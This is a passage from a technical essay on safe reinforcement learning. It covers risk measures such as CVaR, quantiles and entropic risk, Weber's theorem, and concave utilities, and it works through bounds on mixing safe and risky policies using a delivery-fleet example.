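*Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?* (Acciaio and Svindland, 2013) shows this reversal for CVaR and for the sum of mean loss and variance, which are convex when one splits stakes and concave when one draws lots. It also proves that, among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes and reward diversification, expected loss is essentially the only one that is convex in lotteries. Such measures are averse to spread, so a gamble is at least as risky as a sure loss equal to its expected loss. But a gamble is also a lottery over sure losses, so if the measure were convex in lotteries, the gamble could be no riskier than the average of those losses. Both bounds equal the expected loss, so the risk must equal it too.

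This seems to conflict with the worst case over several models, which is cautious yet convex in lotteries. CVaR is also a worst case over models. The mean of the worst tenth is the largest expected cost over all models that raise no outcome's probability more than tenfold. But these models can also change the coin's odds, whereas the models for icy and wet winters leave them at a half. In the example with a score of 6.25, the worst model sends only a quarter of runs to the gamble and makes the gamble lose every time.

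An operator who must limit CVaR can still use lotteries, at a price. For any threshold t, the quantity

t + 10 × E[the amount by which cost exceeds t]

is at least the mean of the worst tenth, and for the best choice of t it is equal. With t fixed in advance, it is linear in lotteries, so limiting it makes mixing safe. The price is that every policy must meet the limit with the same t. In the example, the sure cost of 5 needs t = 5 and the gamble needs t = 0, so no common threshold admits both.

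### Quantiles, exponential costs and absolute limits

Some constraints have a convex feasible set even though the cost function isn't convex. The table shows five measures applied to a lottery between a sure cost of 0 and a sure cost of 10.

| Measure | Weight 0.05 on the cost of 10 | Weight 0.5 | Convex cost? | Convex feasible set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.5 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Variance | 4.75 | 25 | no | no |
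| Mean of the worst tenth | 5 | 10 | no | no |
| 90% quantile | 0 | 10 | no | yes |
| Highest possible cost | 10 | 10 | no | yes |

The 90% quantile, called value at risk in finance, is the lowest level that costs stay at or below in at least 90% of runs. If one policy always costs 0 and another always costs 10, the quantile of their mixture stays at 0 until the weight on the costly policy passes 0.1, then jumps to 10, so interpolating between the two policies' quantiles is useless for predicting it. But as Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keeping this quantile at or below a threshold is the same as letting costs exceed the threshold in at most 10% of runs. The probability of exceeding the threshold is linear in the policy weights, so the feasible set is convex. If a safe policy exceeds the threshold in 2% of runs and a faster one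 in 50%, an operator can give the faster policy a weight of up to 1/6.

Jung and colleagues argue that the choice between a quantile and CVaR depends on the use. An insurer setting a premium needs to know how large the bad losses are, while a maker of driverless cars needs a guarantee on the probability of an accident. They also note that CVaR is never below the corresponding quantile. A lottery between two policies that meet a CVaR limit therefore always meets the quantile limit at the same threshold, even though it can break the CVaR limit. In the earlier example, the lottery with a score of 6.25 has a cost above 5 in only 2.5% of runs.

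Many financial economists dislike value at risk because it can penalise diversification and doesn't measure how large the extreme losses are. CVaR has neither fault. Yet a lottery over policies that each meet a value-at-risk limit also meets that limit, while a lottery over policies that each meet a CVaR limit can exceed it. Staying safe under mixing makes a risk measure convenient to use with mixed policies, but doesn't make it a good description of harm.

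A limit on entropic risk can also be rewritten as a linear constraint. The entropic risk of a cost X is log E[e^X], which gives large costs extra weight. Guaranteed costs of 0 and 2 have risks of 0 and 2, but a fair lottery between them has a risk of 1.43, above the average of 1. The measure is concave in the lottery's probabilities, but limiting it to 1 is equivalent to limiting E[e^X] to e, and E[e^X] is linear in those probabilities. The highest probability of the cost of 2 that meets this limit is 1/(e + 1), or about 0.27. Interpolating the original risks would give 0.5, where the actual risk of 1.43 exceeds the limit.

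A rule that costs must never exceed some level has a convex feasible set, since a mixture of two policies that never break it never breaks it either. But a mixture that gives any positive weight to a policy that sometimes breaks the rule will sometimes break it too. Rewriting the rule as a limit on the probability of breaking it makes the constraint linear but doesn't help. The limit is zero, and no policy can have a probability below zero, so no safe policy leaves slack for a risky one.

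### Weber's theorem

Expected losses, quantile limits and entropic limits all reduce to a limit on the average of some function of the cost. Weber (2006) shows in *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency* that this is no accident. He considers risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, never fall when losses grow, and rise by one unit when every loss rises by one unit. He asks when both the acceptable positions and the rejected ones are closed under mixing, so that a lottery over two acceptable positions is acceptable and a lottery over two rejected positions is rejected. Under mild technical conditions, this happens exactly when the limit has the form

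E[ℓ(X)] ≤ z

for some loss function ℓ that never decreases and some number z. For expected loss, ℓ(x) is x. For a quantile, it is 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and for entropic risk it is an exponential.

The lotteries over a finite list of outcomes form a flat-sided solid. The core of the proof is that if the acceptable and rejected lotteries form two convex sets that together fill this solid, a plane must separate them. The plane corresponds to a linear function of the probabilities. This function is a probability-weighted average of numbers attached to the outcomes, and those numbers are the values of ℓ.

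One technical condition of the theorem requires an outcome so good that, for any loss, combining the outcome with a small enough chance of that loss is still acceptable. The highest possible cost fails this condition, so the theorem does not cover a rule that cost must never exceed a limit. CVaR meets the condition but fails the mixing test, as Weber shows with a counterexample for every tail size.

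It is less obvious why mixing two rejected positions should always give another rejected position. The hill and valley routes each break a limit of 2, but a mixture of them meets it, which seems fine. The theorem doesn't apply to them because their cost depends on two distributions, one for each kind of winter. Two expected-loss limits imposed at once also fail this half of the test, since mixing two policies that each break a different limit can produce one that meets both. So a constraint can be safe to mix without having Weber's form.

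Weber wants both properties so that decisions stay consistent over time. He asks, "Why should we reject a position today, if we accept it tomorrow anyway?" A regulator who limits the mean of the worst tenth to 5 would reject the fair lottery, which scores 6.25, before the coin lands, but would accept whichever policy the coin then picked. Weber proves that, under weak conditions, only limits on an expected loss avoid both this reversal and the opposite one.

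The same class of measures appears in forecasting. A risk measure is elicitable if some scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report it honestly. *Portfolio Optimization under Shortfall Risk Constraint* (2015) credits Weber with first showing that, under some regularity conditions, elicitable risk measures have the expected-loss form.

### Expected utility is linear

Weber also observes that his limits amount to a minimum on expected utility, which a rational agent maximises in the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their theory rests on the independence axiom. If someone prefers A to B, for any C they also prefer a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C to one that gives B with probability p and otherwise C. Together with some milder axioms, this implies that the person ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of a number attached to each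 outcome, so their utility is linear in lotteries.

Interpolation needs only that a lottery over policies be worth at least the weighted average of their values, so a linear utility is enough. Strict concavity is a much stronger assumption, because it can make a coin flip between two equally good policies better than both, whereas the independence axiom implies that the flip is exactly as good as either.

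Risk aversion is a different kind of concavity. A merchant whose satisfaction is the square root of wealth prefers a sure 50, which gives satisfaction of about 7.1, to a coin flip between 0 and 100, which gives 5 on average. The merchant's utility is concave in money but linear in the lottery's probabilities, since 5 is exactly the average of √0 and √100. An agent can therefore be arbitrarily risk-averse and still gain nothing from randomising for its own sake.

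### Where concave utilities come from

One reason to use a strictly concave utility anyway is exploration. A learning system that hasn't yet identified which situations are valuable may benefit from visiting all of them, and Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) recommend this in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* when rewards are sparse or poorly specified. The usual objective is entropy, the sum of −d log d over all states, which is highest when visits are spread evenly. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes it as strictly concave in the occupancy measure. For example, a policy that always keeps a robot in the same one of two rooms has an entropy of 0, while a fair lottery between the two such policies has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69.

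Caution about models or stakeholders can also make utility concave. The lowest expected value under any of several models is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave, as is the expected benefit of the worst-off group. If one delivery plan is worth 100 to the north of a city and 0 to the south, and another is worth the reverse, each has a minimum of 0. A fair lottery between them gives both districts an expected value of 50. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, connect such preferences to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's relaxation of the expected-utility axioms, which replaces the expectation with a nonlinear measure. They interpret this as aversion to uncertainty about the model, separate from ordinary risk aversion.

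Diminishing returns also make utility concave when they apply to average outcomes. *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks* (Agrawal and Devanur, 2014) studies a decision maker who picks one of several actions in each round and then sees a list of results. The goal is to maximise a concave function of the average results while keeping that average inside a convex set. The paper applies the model to areas including network routing, crowdsourcing and online advertising. If the value of serving two regions is the sum of the square roots of their average deliveries, sending 100 parcels to the same region every round is worth 10, while alternating between the regions is worth about 14.1. This argument is strong because the average is over rounds that take place, so both regions get their parcels.

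In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond gave a moral reason for preferring a lottery to any of its outcomes. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients with equal claims to it, so giving it to either patient is equally good. Many people think that flipping a coin is better than choosing either patient outright, because it gives both a fair chance. That judgement violates the independence axiom. Defenders of the axiom can reply that the outcomes are incompletely described, because "the first patient gets the dose after a fair draw" is a different and better outcome than "the first patient gets the dose". Utility is linear again under the fuller description. But the value of a policy then depends on whether a lottery chose it, so averaging the values of the policies on their own no longer gives the lottery's value.

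### When consistent behaviour has value

Mixing can also destroy value. Suppose two depots must each deliver in the morning or in the afternoon, and their deliveries are useful only if both choose the same time. "Always morning" and "always afternoon" are each worth 1. If each depot draws its own policy, choosing the morning with probability w, they match with probability

w² + (1 − w)²

which is 1 at both ends and 1/2 in the middle. This utility is convex in w, and a lottery can be worth less than either of the policies it mixes. Averaging the two values would give a false guarantee.

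The depots can avoid the loss by sharing one draw, which makes the value linear again. Similarly, customers who plan around a delivery time lose little if the firm draws a schedule once and publishes it, but a lot if they have to guess. So the value of consistency is mainly a reason to avoid separate or secret draws, though it also counts against randomizing when people must plan before the draw. Other utilities, such as those with diminishing returns over a set of chosen items, need not be concave in policies and require different methods.

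### Average behaviour and single runs

Research on reinforcement learning usually defines these nonlinear goals as functions of the occupancy measure. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) defines a convex Markov decision process as one in which the decision maker minimises a convex function of the occupancy measure, or equivalently maximises a concave one. Ying and colleagues add a constraint that is convex in the same measure, which gives a general class of problems that satisfy both assumptions of interpolation. Other papers use the terms concave utility or general utility. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, considers a family of utility functions indexed by a parameter.

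With a linear utility and one cost limit, a lottery over at most two deterministic policies can reach an optimum. A strictly concave utility can have its maximum in the interior of the set of occupancy measures. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this set has dimension |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A lottery over |S|(|A| − 1) + 1 deterministic policies can therefore reach any point in the set. With 10 states and 3 actions, that could mean 21 policies.

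Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic difficulty in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. The occupancy measure describes average behaviour over infinitely many runs, but an agent may run only once. Let d be the share of time that the agent spends in each state during one run. A convex Markov decision process maximises U(E[d]), the utility of average behaviour. Someone who experiences a single run gets E[U(d)], the average utility of behaviour. The two are equal if U is linear. If U is concave,

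U(E[d]) ≥ E[U(d)]

and the official figure overstates what a typical run is worth. The robot that draws a room at random has an entropy of 0.69 on paper, but in every run it sees only one room. For a convex cost the inequality points the other way, so the official figure understates the harm. A lottery that picks the motorway-only policy with probability 1/3 and the minor-roads policy otherwise matches the expert driver perfectly on average, while each run has a divergence of 1.10 or 0.41. Both errors flatter the lottery, and whether average safety is good enough is a question in its own right.

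Mutti and colleagues bound what is lost by optimising average behaviour when only n runs will take place. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

4LT√(2S log(4T/δ)/n)

where T is the length of a run, S is the number of states, and L limits how fast the utility can change. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. It is very loose for small n. With three states, six steps, L = 1 and 95% confidence, it comes to about 146 for a single run, although no two behaviours can then differ in utility by more than 2. It tells us something only after about 5,300 runs.

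Their experiments are better evidence that the gap matters. In a three-state exploration problem with runs of six steps, a policy optimised for single runs visited the states evenly every time. A policy optimised for average behaviour chose at random in every state and sometimes visited the states unevenly. In an imitation problem with runs of twelve steps, the expert spent a third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. The single-run policy reproduced this split exactly, while the average-behaviour policy often missed it. The single-run policies used no randomness and kept track of where the agent had been, choosing each action to correct the balance.

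These problems are deliberately tiny, but Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) prove a related general result in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*. For some convex objectives, every policy that depends only on the current state does worse in single runs than some policy with memory. A lottery over policies can be converted into a single memoryless policy with the same average behaviour, but that policy may distribute the behaviour differently across runs, so its average utility per run can differ.

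Judging each run separately removes the objection and restores linearity. U(d) can be computed from the record of a single run, so its expected value, E[U(d)], is linear in lotteries whatever the shape of U. Interpolation then works exactly, but mixing itself no longer earns a bonus. The difficulty is now computational. Mutti and colleagues recover an ordinary Markov decision process by including the whole history so far in each state, but the number of such states grows exponentially with the length of the run. Santos and colleagues store only the visits accumulated so far and search ahead from the current position instead of solving the whole problem in advance.

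The objection matters less when there are more independent draws. A company that draws a language model for each of a million conversations will see something very close to the average behaviour, but the delivery firm that flips its coin on 1 January gets only one draw a year.

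## How far one can move from a safe policy towards a better one

When the constraint is convex and the utility is concave, we can work out how much weight a lottery can give to a risky policy without violating the constraint, and how much utility it must give up to stay within it. The simplest case is a lottery between two safe policies.

### Mixing policies that are already safe

When the cost is convex, every lottery between two safe policies is safe. For example, a fair lottery between the idle and cautious fleets has an expected 0.5 accidents and a value of 20.

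That is worse than using the cautious policy alone, which has a utility of 40 and satisfies the limit. When utility is linear, a mixture never has higher utility than the best policy in it. But mixing safe policies is also useful for extending a few examples of safe behaviour to a whole region of safe policies, even if nobody has written the limit down.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a learning method based on this idea. In its example, drivers all obey the same rules but have different destinations and tastes. The learner is given demonstrations of their driving, but not the rules or what each driver wants. The method describes each driver's policy by a list of features, the expected discounted totals of quantities such as speed, heading and crashes. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these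 features, with unknown weights.

The learner then treats a policy as safe if its features are a weighted average of the features of the demonstrated policies. These averages form the convex hull of the demonstrations. Any policy in the hull has the same costs as some lottery over safe policies, so it is safe too, even if it behaves differently from every demonstration. Because the hull has flat sides, the learner can describe it with linear constraints and solve the problem with a standard algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes.

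The hull can exclude policies that are safe. If the delivery firm's records contain only idle and cautious years, the learner will never plan for more than one expected accident, although the true limit is two. It cannot safely allow more, because the records would look the same if the limit were one. Lindner and colleagues prove in general that, for any policy outside the hull, there are limits and goals under which every demonstration would be optimal and that policy would be unsafe. The hull is therefore the largest set of policies that the learner can know to be safe from demonstrations alone.

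More demonstrations enlarge the convex hull of the demonstrated policies. If each demonstrator behaves optimally for a goal drawn at random, and the learner's own goal comes from the same distribution, the hull eventually contains a policy as good as the best safe one. The proof assumes that goals, like costs, are weighted sums of the features. The best safe policy is then at a corner of the true safe set, and the hull contains it once someone demonstrates that corner. In theory this can take a very large number of demonstrations, since the number of corners is typically of order n^(d/2) for n limits and d features. With five limits and ten features, that suggests about 3,000 corners, and the theorem then requires roughly 690,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence. Safety holds from the first demonstration.

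In practice, far fewer demonstrations were enough. Lindner and colleagues tested the method in a simulated four-way road junction and in small grid worlds with rewarding cells and limits on how often the agent could visit certain cells. In the grids, its policies were always safe and came closer to the best safe policy as it received more demonstrations. At the junction, it needed about 200 demonstrations to score well. It stayed safe there when the demonstrations included only left and right turns but the task was to go straight, and when the demonstrations took place among defensive drivers but the test used aggressive ones.

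A simpler method, which replays the best demonstrated policy, did just as well in the grids as long as the environment stayed the same. But when the grid's response to actions changed, the replayed policies became unsafe. The hull defines which outcomes are acceptable, so the learner can look for a new way to achieve them.

Lindner and colleagues also tried inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. It often produced unsafe policies, and they prove that this can be unavoidable. When there is no limit to satisfy, some deterministic policy always maximises the reward, but the best policy under a limit may need randomness, as in the two-state example.

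In the driving experiments, when there were few demonstrations, the search sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car then stopped before the junction and scored zero. The method also depends on every demonstration being safe. If the firm's records included one bold year, the hull would include policies with up to five expected accidents. And when the learner estimates the features from a finite number of trips, the basic guarantee allows a small violation of the limits.

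### Aiming at a target instead of a maximum

A lottery over policies can also reach a target that lies between their outcomes. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects work on agents that aim for a particular outcome instead of the highest possible score. The motive is that maximising an imperfect measure tends to produce extreme behaviour, while a moderate target leaves many policies to choose from.

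The simplest task is to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a number E. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, show that this is possible exactly when E lies between the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy attains. The proof is a lottery between the policy that minimises the total and the policy that maximises it, with weight

w = (E − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

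on the maximising policy. They immediately warn against using it. An agent told to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. With the right odds, the expected temperature would be perfect.

Their algorithm mixes moderate actions instead. Suppose an agent wants 2.5 apples on average, from a market that sells packs of three and lets each customer buy one or two packs. Staying at home yields no apples, and walking to the market yields between three and six. The agent can walk with probability 5/6 and buy one pack, and stay at home otherwise. It could also take a bus that reaches the market before closing time with probability 2/3. The bus yields between two and four apples on average, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. So the agent always takes the bus and, if it gets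 there in time, aims for an average of 3.75 apples, a quarter of the way from three to six, by buying one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs otherwise.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this to several quantities at once. The user specifies a convex region of acceptable expected totals, for example ten pieces of fruit in any combination of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. With d quantities, the algorithm finds d + 1 reference policies whose expected totals form the corners of a simplex (a triangle if d is 2) that overlaps the region, so some mixture of these policies has expected totals within it. At each step, the agent picks one action freely and, where necessary, mixes it with others that bring the expected totals back into the region.

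The region can include safety limits, such as a maximum probability for each of several bad events. For the fleet, a firm could require a value of at least 50 and at most two expected accidents. Any lottery that draws the moderate policy with probability between 1/4 and 1/2, and the cautious one otherwise, meets both requirements. Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom of choice to favour actions that are close to a trusted default or that keep the world predictable. They have not proved that suitable reference policies can be found quickly, but in their experiments the number of attempts grew only in proportion to d.

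### The interpolation bound

The lottery between the cautious and moderate fleets works although the moderate policy breaks the limit. To see how far this can go, suppose that a safe policy π₀ has slack δ and a risky policy π₁ has excess ε, so that

C(π₀) = b − δ and C(π₁) = b + ε

By convexity of the cost,

C(wπ₁ + (1 − w)π₀) ≤ wC(π₁) + (1 − w)C(π₀)

Substituting the two costs turns the right-hand side into

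w(b + ε) + (1 − w)(b − δ) = b − δ + w(δ + ε)

This is at most b if

w ≤ δ/(δ + ε)

So every weight up to δ/(δ + ε) is safe. Slater's condition matters here because this largest weight is positive only if the safe policy has some slack (δ > 0).

By concavity of the utility,

U(wπ₁ + (1 − w)π₀) ≥ wU(π₁) + (1 − w)U(π₀)

Subtracting both sides from U(π₁) shows that the mixture is worth less than the risky policy by at most

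(1 − w)[U(π₁) − U(π₀)]

At the largest safe weight, 1 − w equals ε/(δ + ε), so the loss is at most

ε/(δ + ε) × [U(π₁) − U(π₀)]

If U(π₀) is not negative, we can drop its term from the concavity inequality, which leaves

U(mixture) ≥ δ/(δ + ε) × U(π₁)

The lottery therefore keeps at least the fraction δ/(δ + ε) of the risky policy's utility. This fraction depends only on the ratio of slack to excess. If the slack equals the excess, the lottery keeps at least half the utility, and if the slack is nine times the excess, it keeps at least 90%. When no policy exceeds the limit by more than 1 and the largest slack is ρ, the fraction is at least ρ/(1 + ρ). The same fraction is guaranteed for some constraints that change unpredictably.

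These bounds compare the lottery with the risky policy π₁. They also apply to the best feasible policy if π₁ is at least as useful as every feasible policy, which is true if π₁ has the highest utility of all policies. If π₁ is merely better than π₀, the lottery's utility may be far below that of the best feasible policy.

The fraction also depends on where utility is zero. If idle vans cost the firm 100 in rent and wages, the idle policy is worth −100. A lottery that gives the bold policy a weight of 2/5 is then worth 40 − 60 = −20, not 40. The bound on the loss still holds, because the loss is 120, which is 3/5 of the difference of 200 between the two policies. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the loss, but it can make the fraction meaningless.

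When there are several limits, each sets a maximum weight for the risky policy, and the smallest of these weights satisfies all the limits. If the accident limit allows a weight of 1/2 but a noise limit allows only 1/3, the lottery can use 1/3.

### The fleet's best lottery

The fleet has two safe policies and two risky ones, which gives four pairs of one safe and one risky policy. With a limit of two expected accidents, the largest safe weight and the value for each pair are as follows.

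| Safe policy | Risky policy | Slack δ | Excess ε | Weight on risky policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Bold | 2 | 3 | 2/5 | 40 |
| Idle | Moderate | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 53.3 |
| Cautious | Bold | 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 55 |
| Cautious | Moderate | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 60 |

The lottery between idle and bold keeps exactly 2/5 of bold's value, so no larger fraction can be guaranteed in general. This is also true when the lottery is compared with the best feasible policy. If the firm found a fifth policy with two expected accidents and a value of 100, the lottery would be worth exactly 2/5 of the best value the limit allows.

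For the other pairs, the fraction can be much too pessimistic. It gives only 25 for cautious with bold because it leaves out the value of the safe policy. The bound on the loss gives the correct 55.

The table also shows that the best lottery need not include the safest policy or the most useful one. Idle has the most slack, but years spent idle produce no value. Bold has the highest value, but it produces 20 more units than moderate at the expense of two more accidents.

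No lottery over the four policies can beat 60. Each policy satisfies

U ≤ 20 + 20C

with equality for cautious and moderate. Idle is worth 0 against a bound of 20, and bold is worth 100 against a bound of 120. Averaging preserves the inequality, so it holds for every lottery, and a lottery with at most two expected accidents is worth at most 20 + 20 × 2 = 60. The 20 that multiplies C acts as a price per accident, and prices of this kind are the subject of the theory of Lagrange multipliers.

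The fleet's costs are linear, so the formula gives the largest safe weight exactly. If a cost is strictly convex, a larger weight can be safe. Suppose a firm must keep expected accidents at three or fewer in whichever winter is worse, an icy one or a wet one. A slow valley route causes none in an icy winter and two in a wet one, and a hill route causes four in an icy winter and none in a wet one. The valley route's slack and the hill route's excess are both 1, so the formula allows the hill route a weight of 1/2. But a lottery that gives the hill route weight w causes 4w expected accidents in an icy winter and 2(1 − w) in a wet one, so any weight up to 3/4 is safe.

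### The frontier and what a stricter limit costs

The frontier v(b) is the highest utility attainable at limit b. With lotteries, the fleet's frontier rises from 0 at b = 0 to 40 at b = 1, 80 at b = 3 and 100 at b = 5, and is linear between these points. The first accident allowed adds 40 utility, each of the next two adds 20, and each of the last two adds 10.

These diminishing returns are a general consequence of the two assumptions. Take two limits, b₀ and b₁, and let π₀ and π₁ now stand for best policies at those limits. By convexity, their mixture costs at most

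wb₁ + (1 − w)b₀

By concavity, it is worth at least

wv(b₁) + (1 − w)v(b₀)

The best policy at the intermediate limit is worth at least as much as this mixture, so

v(wb₁ + (1 − w)b₀) ≥ wv(b₁) + (1 − w)v(b₀)

and the frontier is concave. (If no policy attains the maximum, the same argument works with policies that come arbitrarily close to it.) Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove this for expected discounted rewards by averaging occupancy measures. They call the frontier the perturbation function, and its concavity is the main step in their result on duality.

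Without lotteries, the frontier can have jumps. The fleet's value, for example, jumps from 40 to 80 when the limit reaches 3, so tightening the limit to just below 3 halves the value. A concave frontier cannot drop like this at any limit that leaves some slack.

We can say how much a stricter limit costs. Suppose a safe policy π₀ has slack δ, and the decision maker lowers the limit by κ, with κ no larger than δ. Mix the best policy at the old limit with π₀, giving π₀ the weight κ/δ. The mixture saves at least κ in cost, so it meets the new limit, and it loses at most

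κ/δ × [v(b) − U(π₀)]

If the firm lowers its limit from 2 to 1.5, the cautious policy has slack 1 and the loss is at most 1/2 × (60 − 40) = 10. The frontier at 1.5 is exactly 50.

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) use this bound in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, with utility scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the loss is at most κ/δ. Learning from samples always leaves some error, so many algorithms guarantee only that any violation of the limit is small. Bai and colleagues train against a slightly stricter limit, so that the error uses up the margin rather than breaking the original limit. They tested this on a simulated queue with two constraints and room for five customers. Averaged over 200 runs, the stricter version met both constraints with some slack and earned about the same reward as the version without a margin.

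The same step appears in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024), which studies learning from a fixed dataset. The paper uses a lottery between the best policy and the best policy under a stricter limit to prove that its result is exactly feasible. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) also uses stricter limits, for problems with concave utilities and convex constraints.

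### Dividing the limit by k

The rule becomes simpler when some policy has zero cost and non-negative value, like the idle fleet. Suppose the decision maker divides the limit by k. Drawing the best policy at the old limit with probability 1/k, and the zero-cost policy otherwise, costs at most b/k, so

v(b/k) ≥ v(b)/k

Halving the limit preserves at least half of the utility, and cutting it to a tenth preserves at least a tenth. For the fleet, halving the limit from 2 to 1 lowers the utility from 60 to 40, which is above the guaranteed minimum of 30.

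This helps when the cost estimate may be too low. Suppose the firm's records never overstate accidents but may miss up to half of them, so that the true number is at most twice the recorded number. If the firm holds recorded accidents to one, true accidents cannot exceed two. In general, if an estimate Ĉ satisfies

C/k ≤ Ĉ ≤ C

for every policy, then requiring Ĉ ≤ b/k guarantees that C ≤ b.

This caution also sacrifices only a limited share of the achievable value. The truly best policy has an estimated cost of at most b, and the zero-cost policy has an estimated cost of zero, assuming estimates are never negative. If the estimate is convex in lotteries, a mixture of the two that gives the truly best policy a weight of 1/k has an estimated cost of at most b/k. So the best policy under the stricter estimated limit is worth at least 1/k of the true optimum. This holds even if the records are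 accurate for some policies and wrong for others, as long as the error never exceeds a factor of k.

For the firm, k is 2 and the guaranteed value is 30. If the records miss exactly half of the accidents under every policy, a limit of one recorded accident allows two true accidents, and the firm gets the full value of 60. If the records are complete, the limit is twice as strict as necessary and the firm gets 40. If the estimate can also be too high, by a factor of up to j, the same argument guarantees 1/(jk) of the optimum.

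### The best policy uses the whole budget

The fleet's best lottery causes exactly two expected accidents, the most the firm allows. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for expected rewards and costs, the best allowed policy always reaches the limit exactly if every policy that would be best without the limit breaks it. The reason, which Liu and colleagues also give for lotteries, is that any unused budget could go to a riskier policy. The same reasoning holds for any convex cost and concave utility.

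Suppose that a best feasible policy π* had slack δ > 0, and let π₁ be a best policy without the limit, with excess ε > 0. Then π₁ must be strictly more useful than π*, since otherwise π* would itself be best without the limit. A lottery that draws π₁ with probability w = δ/(δ + ε) and π* otherwise is feasible and worth at least

U(π*) + w[U(π₁) − U(π*)]

which is more than U(π*), so π* was not the best feasible policy after all.

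A policy at the limit isn't necessarily good. The lottery between idle and bold also causes exactly two expected accidents but is worth only 40. The result also depends on allowing lotteries, since the best single policy in the fleet uses only half of the budget. Fan and colleagues similarly warn that the result carries over to neural networks only if the network can represent a policy as good as the true optimum.

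The result is the basis for a training method. Many existing methods check only whether a policy is feasible, so they can settle on one whose cost is well below the limit. The new method pushes the cost towards the limit from either side, while a separate part of each update raises the reward without changing the cost, to a first approximation. On a standard simulated navigation task, it earned more reward and stayed closer to the limit than the methods it was compared with.

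However, Liu and colleagues point out that an optimal policy that uses the whole budget is vulnerable, because any disturbance that raises its expected cost puts it over the limit. An operator who is unsure of the cost can set a lower limit and use all of that smaller budget, and the concavity of the frontier bounds the resulting loss.

### What happens when an assumption fails

Interpolation gains nothing if the safe policy has no slack. Suppose the fleet's limit is zero accidents, and a new policy is worth 100 but causes an expected 0.001 accidents a year. Any lottery that can draw the new policy breaks the limit, so if every policy except idle causes accidents, the firm gets a value of 0. If the firm raises the limit to 0.0009, the idle policy has a slack of 0.0009 and the new policy an excess of 0.0001. The lottery can then give the new policy a weight of 0.9, for a value of 90. A limit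 of exactly zero can therefore lose a lot of value compared with allowing a tiny risk.

If the cost is not convex, the formula can give an unsafe weight. Suppose a firm limits the mean cost of the worst tenth of outcomes to 5 and mixes a sure cost of 0 with a sure cost of 10, as in the earlier table of measures. Slack and excess are both 5, so the formula gives a weight of 1/2, but the mean cost of the worst tenth is then 10. The largest safe weight is 0.05, a tenth of what the formula gives. The firm can still predict the lottery's value at any given weight, but it can no longer choose the weight by averaging costs.

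If the utility is not concave, the lottery can be safe but have no value. Suppose the firm redraws its policy each day, and its only income is a contract that pays 100 if it delivers at least 90% of all parcels over the year. The bold fleet delivers every parcel and the idle fleet delivers none. Drawing the bold fleet with probability 2/5 keeps expected accidents at two, as before, and the interpolation bound would give a value of 40. But the firm delivers only about 40% of the parcels, so it earns nothing.

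## Is a lottery that is safe on average safe?

The delivery firm's best lottery meets the limit of two expected accidents only until the coin lands. In half of all years the coin picks the moderate policy, and the firm then knowingly runs a policy with three expected accidents. This suggests an objection to mixed policies in general:

1. The limit applies to the expected cost before the draw.
2. After the draw, the firm follows a single policy, which may break the limit.
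3. People on the roads that year face the risk of the policy that the firm drew, not the average risk of the two.
4. If the firm draws only once, or if the harm is irreversible, no later good year makes up for a bad one.

So the lottery meets the limit on average but is still unsafe in the sense that matters. People agree on how the lottery works but disagree about whether to judge a risk before or after the draw, and about when bad outcomes average out.

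The draw also makes very bad years more likely. Suppose the number of accidents in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. A single policy with two expected accidents then has five or more in about 5% of years. The lottery between cautious and moderate has five or more in 9% of years, and the lottery between idle and bold in 22%, although all three average two accidents a year. The limit also doesn't cap how dangerous the riskier policy can be. The firm could mix the cautious policy with one that causes 1,001 expected accidents, choosing the latter with probability 1/1,000, and the average would still be two.

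*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) criticises constrained Markov decision processes in general because the best policy under an expected-cost limit may mix rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent excessive caution. In the paper's example, an agent earns 1 for each step it stays and nothing when it leaves, which ends the run. It must earn as much as possible while keeping its expected total at or below 1. If the discount factor is close to 1, the best memoryless policy stays with a probability of about 1/2 at each step. It earns nothing on about half of runs and more than 1 on about a quarter. An agent that remembers what it has done can stay once, then leave, and earn exactly 1 on every run. The two policies are equally good under an expected-cost limit, so the limit doesn't steer a learning system towards the reliable one.

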